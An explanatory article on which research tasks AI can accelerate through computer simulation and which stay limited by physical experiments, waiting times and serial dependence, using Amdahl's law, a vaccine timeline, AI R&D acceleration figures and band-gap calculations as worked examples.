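# Which tasks AI can speed up through simulation, and which need physical experiments

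## What counts as simulation and what counts as a physical experiment

Scientists and engineers can test an idea on the real thing or on a computer model of it, and the two kinds of test can run at very different speeds. With enough processors, a chess program can play millions of games against itself overnight, but a study of a drug's effect over one year takes at least a year, however many processors the researchers have. Artificial intelligence (AI) can therefore speed up some tasks far more than others, and anyone forecasting its effects on science, medicine or industry needs a way to tell those tasks apart.

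Computer models of physical systems are much older than today's AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) traces their first scientific use to meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, and lists astrophysics, economics, epidemiology and medicine among the fields that have since adopted them.

### The basic terms

A **simulator** is a program that predicts how a system will behave, so that people can try out a design or an action without the real system. *The Rise of AI-Driven Simulators* (Foster, Parkes and Zheng, 2020) describes how a weather simulator works. The program divides a region such as North America into small cells, each with values for properties such as temperature and pressure. It starts from measured values, then repeatedly applies rules that use the state of each cell and its neighbours to calculate that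 cell's state a short time later, such as a minute. Repeating this step enough times produces a forecast for next week, which is useful because the computation takes much less than a week. Some simulators run slower than the real system. For example, a program that follows the individual atoms of a protein may need days of computing to cover a tiny fraction of a second of the molecule's motion.

A **physical experiment** is a trial on the real system (a material, machine, cell, animal or person) that gives no result until the system has run. Growing bacteria in a dish to see whether an antibiotic kills them is a physical experiment, and it takes as long as the bacteria take to grow.

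Philosophers disagree about where simulation ends and experiment begins. Some hold that a simulation literally is an experiment. Gilbert and Troitzsch, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, answered that an experimenter controls the actual object of interest, such as the chemicals in a flask, while someone running a simulation works on a model of it. But many real experiments also use a stand-in, such as a mouse in place of a patient in a drug study. A forecaster can set most of this dispute aside and count a trial as an experiment if its result has to wait for a physical process to run its course. For example, in the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working hydraulic scale model of San Francisco Bay to study possible engineering works there, a case described in an earlier edition of the Encyclopedia's *Computer Simulations in Science*. People reasonably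 call the model a simulation, but water had to flow through it, so for questions of speed it counts as an experiment.

A **surrogate model** is a fast learned model that approximates a slower simulator or a set of measurements. An engineer might run an airflow simulator on a few hundred wing shapes, train a neural network to approximate the results, and then use the network to estimate the drag of a million more shapes. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a surrogate inherits the limitations of the simulations behind it and adds its own approximation error. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that accuracy may drop when the surrogate extrapolates beyond its training data. This matters because engineers are often looking for unusual designs. They usually search broadly with the surrogate and then confirm the promising designs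 with the full simulator.

Even when the full simulator confirms a design, the simulator may be wrong about the real world. **Validation** means checking a simulator's predictions against measurements of the real system, as when engineers put a model wing in a wind tunnel and compare the measured lift with the predicted lift. Engineers distinguish it from verification, which means checking only whether the program solves its own equations accurately enough. Modellers can do much of verification on the computer alone, by making the grid finer and checking whether the output settles on a stable answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often turn to simulation precisely where the measurements needed for validation are sparse, so they may have to check parts of the simulator separately against whatever experiments exist. In practice, verification and validation are not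 always separate, because modellers sometimes choose equations whose errors happen to cancel out the errors of the computation.

The remaining terms concern time. **Latency** is the time from starting one experiment to having its result; a bacterial culture that must grow for ten days has a latency of ten days. **Throughput** is the number of experiments or finished results per unit of time; a laboratory that keeps a hundred such cultures going at once gets ten results a day on average. The hundred incubators have done nothing to the latency, and the first result still arrives on day ten. A formula in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), written for AI agents that run machine-learning trials side by side, keeps the two quantities apart:

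T = Nη/τ

Here T is throughput, N is the number of trials under way at once, and τ is the time one trial takes, including evaluation, queueing and logging the result. The factor η lies between 0 and 1 and falls when parallel trials interfere with one another. More money can often raise N, but sometimes nobody can lower τ.

The physical step is not always the largest source of latency in an experiment. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) considers an instrument that must react to a crack while it is spreading through a material. To follow a crack that grows by one micrometre a second, at a resolution of 100 nanometres, the instrument should complete its cycle of reading, computing and moving in under 10 milliseconds. Sending a 100-megabyte image over a standard fast network link takes about 80 milliseconds. Faster computing would help a good deal here, but would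 make almost no difference to the ten-day culture.

**Serial dependence** is the need to know one experiment's result before designing the next. A chemist may have to learn which of ten variants of a molecule binds best to a protein before deciding which variants to make in the following round. Ten such rounds of ten days each take a hundred days, and more incubators will not shorten that. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He accepts that such sequences may set a minimum duration for a large project such as a cancer cure. He also thinks that many of the most important discoveries in biology, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. Researchers therefore need to find out case by case how much of a task is serial.

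A **closed loop** is a cycle in which a system proposes a trial, gets the result and chooses the next trial without waiting for a person. A chess program that improves by playing itself is a closed loop inside a computer. In a self-driving laboratory, the loop has a physical part. A robot mixes a sample and measures it, and software uses the measurement to pick the next recipe. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, reserve the term for systems that need no human intervention, and call a system semi-closed if a person still has to collect the measurements or reset the equipment. Closing the loop removes the hours a finished sample spends waiting for a person, but it does not make the chemicals react faster. Volk and Abolhasani note that a slow reaction limits the throughput of an otherwise efficient platform if it cannot run several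 reactions in parallel.

### Steps rather than fields

Classifying research as fast or slow works better for individual steps than for whole fields such as software or biology. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius et al., 2025) divides biomedical research into nine tasks, which run from reading the literature through forming hypotheses and designing experiments to data analysis and publication. It classes only one of them, executing the experiment, as physical. A computer may therefore be able to do much of a biologist's work. But that one physical task can take up most of a project's time, so counting the tasks is of little use without knowing how long each one takes.

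A single project can also move between simulation and physical experiment several times. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents generate ten thousand candidate compositions, and simulations cut these to forty. The programme then picks six to synthesise, but only two fit into the instrument's schedule. Faster computers could increase the number of candidates to ten million, but they wouldn't add any slots to that schedule.

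### From exact rules to no simulator at all

Whether a computer can stand in for an experiment depends on how much people know about the system, and there is a range.

Systems with exact rules, such as the board game Go, are at one end of the spectrum. A program that applies the rules of Go reproduces the game exactly, so its results don't need to be validated against games on a physical board. Similarly, a program can check each line of a mathematical proof written in a formal language against the rules of logic. The cost of computing and the difficulty of the problem limit this work.

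The next group consists of systems whose equations scientists know but can solve only approximately and with a lot of computation. Airflow is the standard example. The equations of fluid motion are well established, but turbulent air contains eddies smaller than any practical grid cell, so the simulation has to account for them in some other way. One common remedy, described in the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to add an artificial viscosity to the large-scale flow to represent the energy lost in the small eddies. Such shortcuts can work very well, but only measurements can show where they do. Good equations also don't guarantee that long-range prediction is possible. Amodei points out that even an extremely capable AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, only marginally further ahead than present computers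 can.

Living cells are even harder to simulate, because biologists understand only part of how they work. *E. coli* is the most widely studied microbe, yet Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress* notes that it has hundreds of genes whose function is unknown, and that biologists cannot predict how a combination of mutations will change the organism. A program may accurately predict some well-studied part of the cell, but it can't do the same for the whole cell, because nobody can write rules for the parts that aren't yet understood.

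Systems at the far end have no trustworthy simulator. The most consequential example is a patient's response to a treatment over several years. Software can predict that response, but doctors and regulators have little basis for accepting the prediction in place of the outcome, because it would have to hold for a patient who ages, develops other illnesses and sometimes misses doses.

Systems can move along this range. Foster and colleagues recall that fifty years before they wrote, weather forecasters struggled to do better than predicting that tomorrow would be like today, whereas forecasts are now often accurate a week or more ahead. Better computers and better measurements to feed into them were both large parts of the reason.

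### Three things AI can do

Claims that AI has sped up some piece of research tend to run together three different contributions.

AI can build the simulator by writing its code, or run it by serving as a surrogate that replaces the most compute-intensive part of the calculation. This helps wherever computation was the slow part.

AI can also search within an existing simulator. The chess program does this when it plays itself, and so does a design program that tests thousands of wing shapes in simulated air. But a powerful search may find designs that do well only because of a flaw in the simulator. Engineers call the resulting loss of real-world performance the simulation-to-reality gap, and games with exact rules don't have this gap.

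AI can also choose or carry out real experiments. These are separate skills. Le Houx gives the example of a robot that changes samples a hundred times a second but follows a rigid script, so it makes no decisions. Choosing well reduces the number of experiments, and good robots shorten the wait between them, but neither changes how long a mouse takes to develop a tumour.

These distinctions explain how a true claim about speed can mislead. If an AI system designed a perfect drug in seconds, the trials in people would still take years, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) observes, so the faster design would barely change when patients get the drug.

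### Why forecasters need the distinction

Much of the evidence about AI progress comes from tasks that can be done entirely on a computer, such as programming, mathematics and games. A computer can score answers to these tasks within moments, which makes progress easy to measure and also easy to achieve, because a system can try again at once. Forecasters who apply the rate of improvement on these tasks to medicine or manufacturing assume that those fields offer equally quick feedback, which they often do not. DeBardeleben even calls the output of AI models a poor measure of scientific capacity, arguing that a laboratory could run millions of hours of AI work and make little progress if its experiments could not keep up.

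Amodei considers the objection that more capable AI should also get better at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, so physical experiments should slow progress less. He replies that no model, however capable, has access to a measurement nobody has made. That seems right, but AI could still greatly reduce the number of measurements a project needs. Amodei expects the physical world to hold AI back heavily at first and progressively less later, as AI helps to invent methods that avoid slow experiments, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what once required live animals. A forecaster who dismisses all of biology as slow will therefore miss both the steps that are already computational and the experiments that a better method could replace.

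To estimate how much AI could speed up a particular task, a forecaster can proceed in four steps:

1. Break the task into its steps, and note how long each one takes and which steps must wait for others.
2. For each physical experiment, judge whether a simulator can replace it.
3. For the experiments that remain, estimate how far better methods, automation or parallel work could shorten them.
4. Combine the results into a speed-up for the whole task, which is the old total time divided by the new total time.

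## Breaking a task into steps and calculating its largest possible speed-up

To estimate how much AI could shorten a project, a forecaster first needs a list of its steps and the time each one takes. That time should be elapsed time, including nights, queues and deliveries, which can differ greatly from hours of labour. For example, Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review of scientific papers took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on a review in each round. A tool that halved the time reviewers spend would save about three hours a round.

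### Listing and labelling the steps

Each step on the list gets one of three labels:

- **Computation:** work that a computer does or could do, such as reading, planning, calculating and writing.
- **Experiment:** work that has to wait for a physical process to run.
- **Waiting:** time that depends on other people and institutions, such as suppliers, ethics committees and journals.

Waiting should have its own label because it is easy to overlook. Hebenstreit and colleagues found reports of average ethics approval times between 50 and 138 days, and an average of 199 days between posting a paper as a preprint and publishing it in a journal.

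*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, an essay by the turbulence researcher Duraisamy, divides the work differently, into five categories: deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. Computation can also be slow, and the essay puts the largest supercomputer calculations in the same category as particle accelerators.

The forecaster also has to note which steps must wait for others. Suppose a team wants an enzyme that keeps working in hot water. The times here are invented:

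| Step | Days | Label | Can start after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Choose enzyme variants to test | 20 | Computation | – |
| B. Wait for a supplier to deliver the DNA | 10 | Waiting | A |
| C. Obtain biosafety approval | 25 | Waiting | – |
| D. Grow cells and test the enzymes | 40 | Experiment | B and C |
| E. Analyse the results and write them up | 30 | Computation | D |

The project takes 100 days because A, B, D and E follow one another. The approval arrives on day 25, while the team is still waiting for the DNA, so it causes no delay. Project managers call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path.

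Now suppose AI makes both computational steps ten times faster. Step A falls from 20 days to 2 and step E from 30 to 3. The DNA now arrives on day 12, but the team can't start its experiment until the approval comes through on day 25. The approval added no time to the original project, but now it adds 13 days, so the project takes 68 days instead of 55 and the speed-up is about 1.5 times instead of 1.8.

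### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would bring limited gains, because some parts of a program have to run in sequence. The formula now named after him applies to any task where only some of the work gets faster.

Let the old time for the whole task be 1. A fraction f of that time goes on work that AI can accelerate, and AI makes this work S times faster. The accelerated part then takes f/S, and the rest still takes 1 − f. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

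Speed-up of the whole task = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

As S grows, f/S shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − f). Some values show how this works:

| Share of time accelerated (f) | Whole task if that share is 10 times faster | If 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

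Making the part that AI can accelerate a hundred times faster instead of ten matters little if that part takes 30% of the time, but a lot if it takes 99%. The upper limit is also very sensitive to small errors in f when f is high. Raising f from 30% to 35% moves the limit from 1.43 to 1.54, but raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the limit, from 10 to 20. For tasks that are almost entirely computational, forecasters should therefore measure the small part that AI can't accelerate most carefully.

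Duraisamy gives an example in which 40% of the work becomes 90 times faster. The whole task then takes 0.6 + 0.4/90, or about 0.604, of its original time, which is a speed-up of about 1.65 times. He describes this as finishing the work about 65% faster, which readers can easily misunderstand because the time falls by only about 40%.

He then applies the law to whole fields. For pure mathematics, he suggests that perhaps 90% of the bottleneck is intellectual and routine work, and that AI could plausibly deliver a tenfold speed-up. For commercial aviation, where companies must build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace fleets, he suggests that the share is 30% and the speed-up about 1.4 times. These shares are guesses, which he offers as a way of thinking and doesn't support with measurements. The tenfold figure for mathematics is an upper limit, which assumes that AI does its 90% instantly.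 If AI did that work ten times faster, the whole would speed up by only 5.3 times.

Duraisamy says that aviation will under no circumstances become ten times faster. That follows if his 30% figure is right, since a tenfold speed-up requires AI to accelerate steps that take up at least 90% of the total time. Anyone who disagrees with him therefore has to dispute that figure.

### When different steps speed up by different amounts

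Most projects contain several kinds of work, and AI will not speed them up equally. Dividing each kind's share of the original time by its own speed-up and adding the results gives the fraction of the original time the project would still take. The overall speed-up is 1 divided by that fraction.

Hebenstreit and colleagues did this for biomedical research. They took 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3 times or much larger (above 10 times for physical tasks and above 50 times for cognitive ones). From these they estimated that current general-purpose AI could make both kinds of task about 2 times faster as researchers adopt it. For highly advanced future systems, they assumed speed-ups of 25 times for physical tasks and 100 times for cognitive ones. These future figures are more a scenario than a forecast, because researchers have reported gains that large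 only for particular tasks under favourable conditions.

Their model also includes time for biological processes, such as tumour growth, which stays the same however good the technology becomes. They apply it to a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of physical work that AI can accelerate and 3 months of biological waiting. If everything except the biological waiting runs twice as fast, the project takes 19.5 months, a speed-up of 1.8 times. With the future figures, it takes 3.6 months, a speed-up of 10 times, and the share of the project spent on biological waiting rises from 8% to 83%.

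A project with more irreducible time gains much less. For example, a project might be 40% cognitive work, 40% physical work and 20% time that nobody can shorten. Under the future figures, it would take 0.4/100 + 0.4/25 + 0.2 = 0.22 of its original time, making it about 4.5 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI and robots could make it at most 5 times faster. With today's estimated speed-up of 2 times for both kinds of work, it would be only 1.7 times faster.

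The model is probably too optimistic because it counts ethics approval and publication as cognitive tasks. The future scenario therefore divides the time a paper spends in a journal's queue by 100, along with the time spent writing it. If 4 of the 24 cognitive months were really waiting time that didn't shrink, the project would take about 7.6 months instead of 3.6, and the speed-up would fall from 10 times to less than 5.

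The team also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, which lasted 72 months on average, twice as long as the hypothetical project, with a similar balance of cognitive and physical work. All seven who answered about experiment design thought the estimated future speed-up was too high. Seven of eight thought the same about running experiments and about generating hypotheses. Four of seven found the future estimates plausible for ethics approval, four of eight for preparing papers, and three of eight for publication. One wrote that the speed of peer review cannot be changed, and all eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. Eight people are too few to show whether the estimates are right, and they were judging a technology that does not yet exist.

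Hebenstreit and colleagues left out the possibility that simulation replaces experiments, because they thought such changes were too hard to predict. Their results therefore describe faster versions of today's methods.

### The COVID-19 vaccine

Design can take up very little of a project's time, as Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the genetic sequence for the vaccine. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and the final large trial, with about 30,000 participants, began on 27 July. Moderna applied for emergency authorisation on 30 November, and the US Food and Drug Administration granted it on 18 December.

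| Period | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Genome published to vaccine designed | 2 | 0.6% |
| Design to first volunteer | 63 | 18% |
| First volunteer to start of final trial | 133 | 39% |
| Start of final trial to application | 126 | 37% |
| Application to authorisation | 18 | 5% |

An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342, a speed-up of less than 1%. Computation could not have sped up the final trial much, because participants needed two doses 28 days apart, and then enough of them had to catch the virus for researchers to compare the vaccine with a placebo.

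But the result depends on when the forecaster counts the task as starting. Moderna could design the vaccine in two days because scientists had spent years developing the technology and studying related coronaviruses. If those years are included, research takes up far more of the total time, so AI has more to accelerate.

The timeline also shows that people can shorten waiting times without AI. Vaccines have usually taken years to develop. Moderna began its final trial while it was still following the volunteers in an earlier one, and the US government paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. A forecaster who used the waiting times from an ordinary vaccine project would have predicted a much later date.

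### Latency and throughput in numbers

The calculations so far are about latency, but many reported speed-ups are gains in throughput, which parallel work can raise without finishing any one project sooner.

A robotic chemistry system carried out 688 experiments in 8 days. Doing them by hand, at an estimated half a day each, would have taken about 344 days, so Hebenstreit and colleagues put the speed-up at around 40 times. The system handled 16 samples in parallel. If all 16 places were always busy, each experiment took about four and a half hours, which is not much quicker than half a day by hand. Most of the gain came from running many experiments at once and working around the clock, so a chemist who needed each result before planning the next experiment would have saved little time.

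Higher throughput brings a result forward when a project needs only one success from many independent attempts. Suppose each attempt takes 10 days and has a 5% chance of working. Trying them one after another takes 200 days on average to produce a success. Running a hundred at once gives a 99% chance of at least one success by day 10. The forecaster therefore has to ask whether later attempts depend on the results of earlier ones.

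### Mistaking the speed of a step for the speed of the whole

The most common error in this area is to report the speed-up of one step as the speed-up of the whole task. According to Hebenstreit and colleagues, a company that runs laboratories for remote customers claims to produce publication-quality data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months. The company also estimates that its customers' time to publication fell from 1.96 years to one year, which is about 2 times faster. Both figures come from the company's own data, and both could be true, because the first covers only data production and the second covers the whole process up to publication.

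Anthropic tests each model it releases on a task from AI research. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading the 52 as a speed-up of real-world training, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

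The company's broader measures are much lower. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. It also says human code review has become a bottleneck, and attributes this to Amdahl's law.

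Evidence on the pace of AI development as a whole comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Its main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). These results supersede an earlier finding in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI.

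On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this claim on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The estimate of about 2 times is uncertain, though even the top of its range is far below 52. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

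Individual productivity is also a poor guide to a company's overall speed-up. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. Amdahl's law could reconcile this estimate with an overall speed-up of 1.9 times if the work that AI helps with became 12 times faster and originally took up about half of the total time. This calculation is only an illustration, because both inputs are uncertain.

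The same gap appears in ordinary software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. These figures measure throughput, so they don't show how much sooner any one program was ready.

### When the steps themselves change

Amdahl's law assumes that a task keeps the same steps and that each step keeps the same share of the original work. AI may change the steps or their shares, so the calculated speed-up can be too high or too low.

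Removing a step can matter far more than speeding up the others. In Hebenstreit and colleagues' 36-month project, the three months of biological waiting limit the speed-up to 10 times. If a simulator could replace the experiment that requires the wait, and everything else went as they assume, the project would take 0.6 months, a speed-up of 60 times. Whether a simulator can replace that experiment depends on the biology and can't be calculated from the formula. Duraisamy calls his own analysis simplistic because the shares could shift once AI crosses some threshold.

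AI can also add steps, such as checking its output. In Duraisamy's first example, AI makes 40% of the work 90 times faster. If people also had to spend a tenth of the task's original time checking the output, the speed-up would fall from 1.65 times to 1.42.

When a step takes less time, people may also do more of it. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies for its research. If every result required fixed amounts of code and other work, the other work would limit how much code engineers could usefully produce. Code could then rise eightfold only if writing it had originally taken at least seven-eighths of their time. If it took less, engineers must now be using more code for each result, perhaps by running tests or building tools that they would once have skipped.

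Some of the extra work would never have been on the original list. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Dividing the old time by the new time would give a very large speed-up, but without AI the company would probably not have done the work at all. A forecaster can reasonably count such work as extra output, but it doesn't make any project already under way finish sooner.

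## How to judge whether a simulator can replace an experiment

Replacing an experiment with a simulation removes the wait for that experiment altogether. To judge whether a simulator can do the job, a forecaster can ask five questions in order:

| Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Do people know the rules that govern the system? | Electrons in a crystal | A cell with hundreds of genes of unknown function |
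| Can a computer apply the rules accurately enough and soon enough? | Tomorrow's weather | The electrical properties of a new material to within 1% |
| Does anyone know the real system's starting state? | A chess position | A block of silicon with unknown impurities |
| Can a program score the result? | The size of a hexagon that has to hold 11 smaller ones | The effect of a new diet on health |
| Has anyone validated the simulator on similar cases? | Weather forecasts, which people can check against measurements every day | A model fitted to semiconductors and then used on insulators |

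Whether a simulator can replace an experiment depends on what people want to use it for. An error of 10% may be harmless when a chemist is choosing which twenty materials to make first, but unacceptable when a company is about to build a factory.

Even when nobody knows the rules that govern a system, a model trained on plenty of measurements can sometimes predict the result of an experiment, as AlphaFold does for the shapes of proteins. Validation is even more important for such a model, because no established theory gives us reason to expect it to work in new cases.

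### Similar checklists from Hassabis and Wei

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a shorter list to choose problems for AI. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he named three features of a suitable problem:

- a massive number of possible combinations to search through
- a clear objective to optimise
- lots of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

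Go has all of these features. It has about 10^170 possible positions, the objective is to win, and a program can apply the rules exactly. Hassabis and Manyika (2026) return to these features in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, where Hassabis adds that the simulator can itself be learned.

The phrase "accurate and efficient simulator" covers several of the five questions. But Hassabis doesn't ask about the starting state, perhaps because it was already available in his best-known successes. A Go program receives the full board position as input, and AlphaFold receives the protein's sequence. In a factory or a hospital, someone has to measure the starting state, and the measurements may be incomplete. The five questions leave out his requirement for a massive search space because a simulator can be just as useful for comparing three options as three billion.

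Hassabis also accepts data in place of a simulator, and those data usually come from experiments. AlphaFold's developers had about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining. Protein folding suited AI partly because biologists had already done this slow work. A forecast for a field without such a collection should include the time needed to build one.

The AI researcher Jason Wei concentrates on scoring. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do that task. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

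- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- a check takes no more than a few seconds
- many checks can run at the same time
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions, as well as separating right from wrong.

Speed matters because AI systems learn from repeated attempts. A system that waits five seconds for each check can try about 17,000 solutions a day, one after another, but one that waits for a ten-day bacterial culture gets three rounds of results a month. Wei's example of an idea that is slow to check is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test for benefits in the general population.

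A simulator can make a slow check fast, but it may give the wrong answer, and then the task lacks Wei's fourth property. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing in advance, such as by writing an answer key. Building and validating a simulator is the same kind of preparation, because years of measurement make later checks quick.

Wei's evidence gives limited support for his law. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that benchmarks without most of the properties that make tasks easy to verify would struggle to become popular, so the record provides little evidence about tasks that are hard to verify. His stronger claim, that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, is also hard to test because people often can't tell in advance whether a task is solvable.

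### The band gap: known rules that cost too much to apply

Knowing the rules of a system may be of little practical use if applying them takes too much computation. One example is predicting a material's band gap, the range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The width of this gap helps determine the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. An engineer might want a computer to predict the band gap of a new material to within 1%, given only the positions of its atoms.

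Physicists have known the governing equation, the Schrödinger equation, since 1926. Its solution is a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. Table salt has 28 electrons for each pair of atoms. On a coarse grid with 10 points in each of three directions, each electron could be in any of 1,000 places, so the number of arrangements is:

(10³)²⁸ = 10⁸⁴

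That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the computer would have to store a number for each arrangement before it could start solving the equation. Every extra electron multiplies the total by 1,000, so a computer with a thousand times as much memory could handle only one more electron. Chemists have much better methods than a simple grid and can get very accurate answers for small molecules, but the amount of computation those methods need also rises steeply with the size of the molecule.

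**Density functional theory (DFT)** works with the density of the electrons, a single number at each point in space, instead of the wavefunction of all the electrons. On the same grid, that means 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. In principle, the density determines the material's lowest energy exactly. But the part of the formula for the more complicated ways electrons affect one another is unknown, so physicists approximate it. The simplest common approximation, the local density approximation (LDA), treats each small region as if it were part of a uniform gas of electrons. LDA is fast, but its band gaps are about 50% too small, according to *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025).

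A more accurate method, called GW, calculates the energy needed to add or remove an electron, allowing for the way the other electrons rearrange themselves in response. For N electrons, the cost of LDA grows roughly as N³ and the cost of GW as N⁴. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a large computer, and GW takes N times as long as LDA, the times are:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
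| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

These times are illustrative, and those in the GW column are probably too low. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (Carvalho, Marif and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an accurate GW calculation takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing time as a basic DFT calculation, based on timings for a crystal with only two atoms in its repeating unit. Even a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only 10 times as many electrons in the same amount of time with LDA, and only 5.6 times as many with GW.

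Computing time limited Großmann and colleagues when they compared several versions of GW with measurements. They had hoped to include 472 materials, some with 28 atoms in the repeating unit, but had to limit the versions that needed the most computation to materials with six atoms or fewer. That left 171 materials, and their most accurate version produced a result for 101 of them. The project used several million processor-hours.

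The most accurate method in the comparison still missed the measured band gap by about 0.3 electronvolts (eV) on average. The median band gap in Carvalho and colleagues' collection of materials is 2.2 eV, so a 1% error would be 0.022 eV. The method would have to become roughly 14 times more accurate to meet the engineer's target.

Some of its good results also depend on errors that happen to cancel. It puts diamond's band gap at 5.64 eV, within 2.5% of the measured 5.5 eV. But the calculation ignores atomic vibrations, which lower the gap by about 0.4 eV. Another error offsets most of this one, and the two may not cancel in a new material.

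The measurements aren't accurate to 1% either. Carvalho and colleagues found more than one published measurement for 249 of their materials, and the highest and lowest values for a material typically differed by 0.20 eV. Even a perfect simulator would appear to have errors when compared with such data. Sometimes the calculation may be more reliable than the measurement. For barium oxide, Großmann and colleagues calculated 4.07 eV, but the measurement in their dataset was 4.8 eV. Two older experiments had found 4.10 and 4.04 eV, and Großmann and colleagues suspect that surface contamination distorted the newer result.

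### Whether AI can find better approximations

Nobody has proved that 1% accuracy is unattainable, and AI might find a way to achieve it with less computation. AlphaFold is an encouraging precedent because it far outperformed approximations that scientists had spent decades refining by hand.

Carvalho and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the difference between the measured band gap and the result of a fast DFT calculation, then used that prediction to correct the calculation. On a set of 132 materials, this cut the average error from 1.13 to 0.41 eV, compared with 0.28 eV for GW. On the materials in that set that the network hadn't seen in training, the error was 0.48 eV. The correction provides most of GW's improvement over DFT with about a thousandth of the compute, but its error is still larger than GW's and far above 1%.

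Another approach is to learn the missing part of DFT. Luise, Huang and Vogels (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, did this with a neural network called Skala, trained on very accurate calculations. On a standard set of chemistry tests, its error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, lower than that of leading approximations that need much more computation. But this result doesn't show that Skala would improve band gap predictions. Carvalho and colleagues explain that the band gap physicists normally read off a DFT calculation would generally differ from the true one even if they knew the missing part exactly.

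The comparison with AlphaFold is also imperfect because AlphaFold's developers had about 170,000 measured structures, while Carvalho and colleagues had only 752 materials with reliable measurements and both of the calculations they needed. A network they trained on a larger set of 3,619 materials with less reliable data performed worse. Researchers may therefore need many more careful measurements to predict band gaps much better, which would bring back some of the laboratory work the simulator was meant to avoid.

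A clever physicist or a very capable AI might also find an approximation that works unusually well for one material, and quantum computers might eventually handle some of these calculations directly. It's hard to predict when either might happen, so forecasters should state when they are relying on one of them.

### When the starting state is unknown

All these calculations describe an ideal crystal. To calculate the band gap of a real block of silicon, an engineer would also need to know which impurities it contains, how much of each, whether its atoms form a regular crystal, and its temperature and pressure. Without this information, even an exact solution of the Schrödinger equation might not give the right answer for that block.

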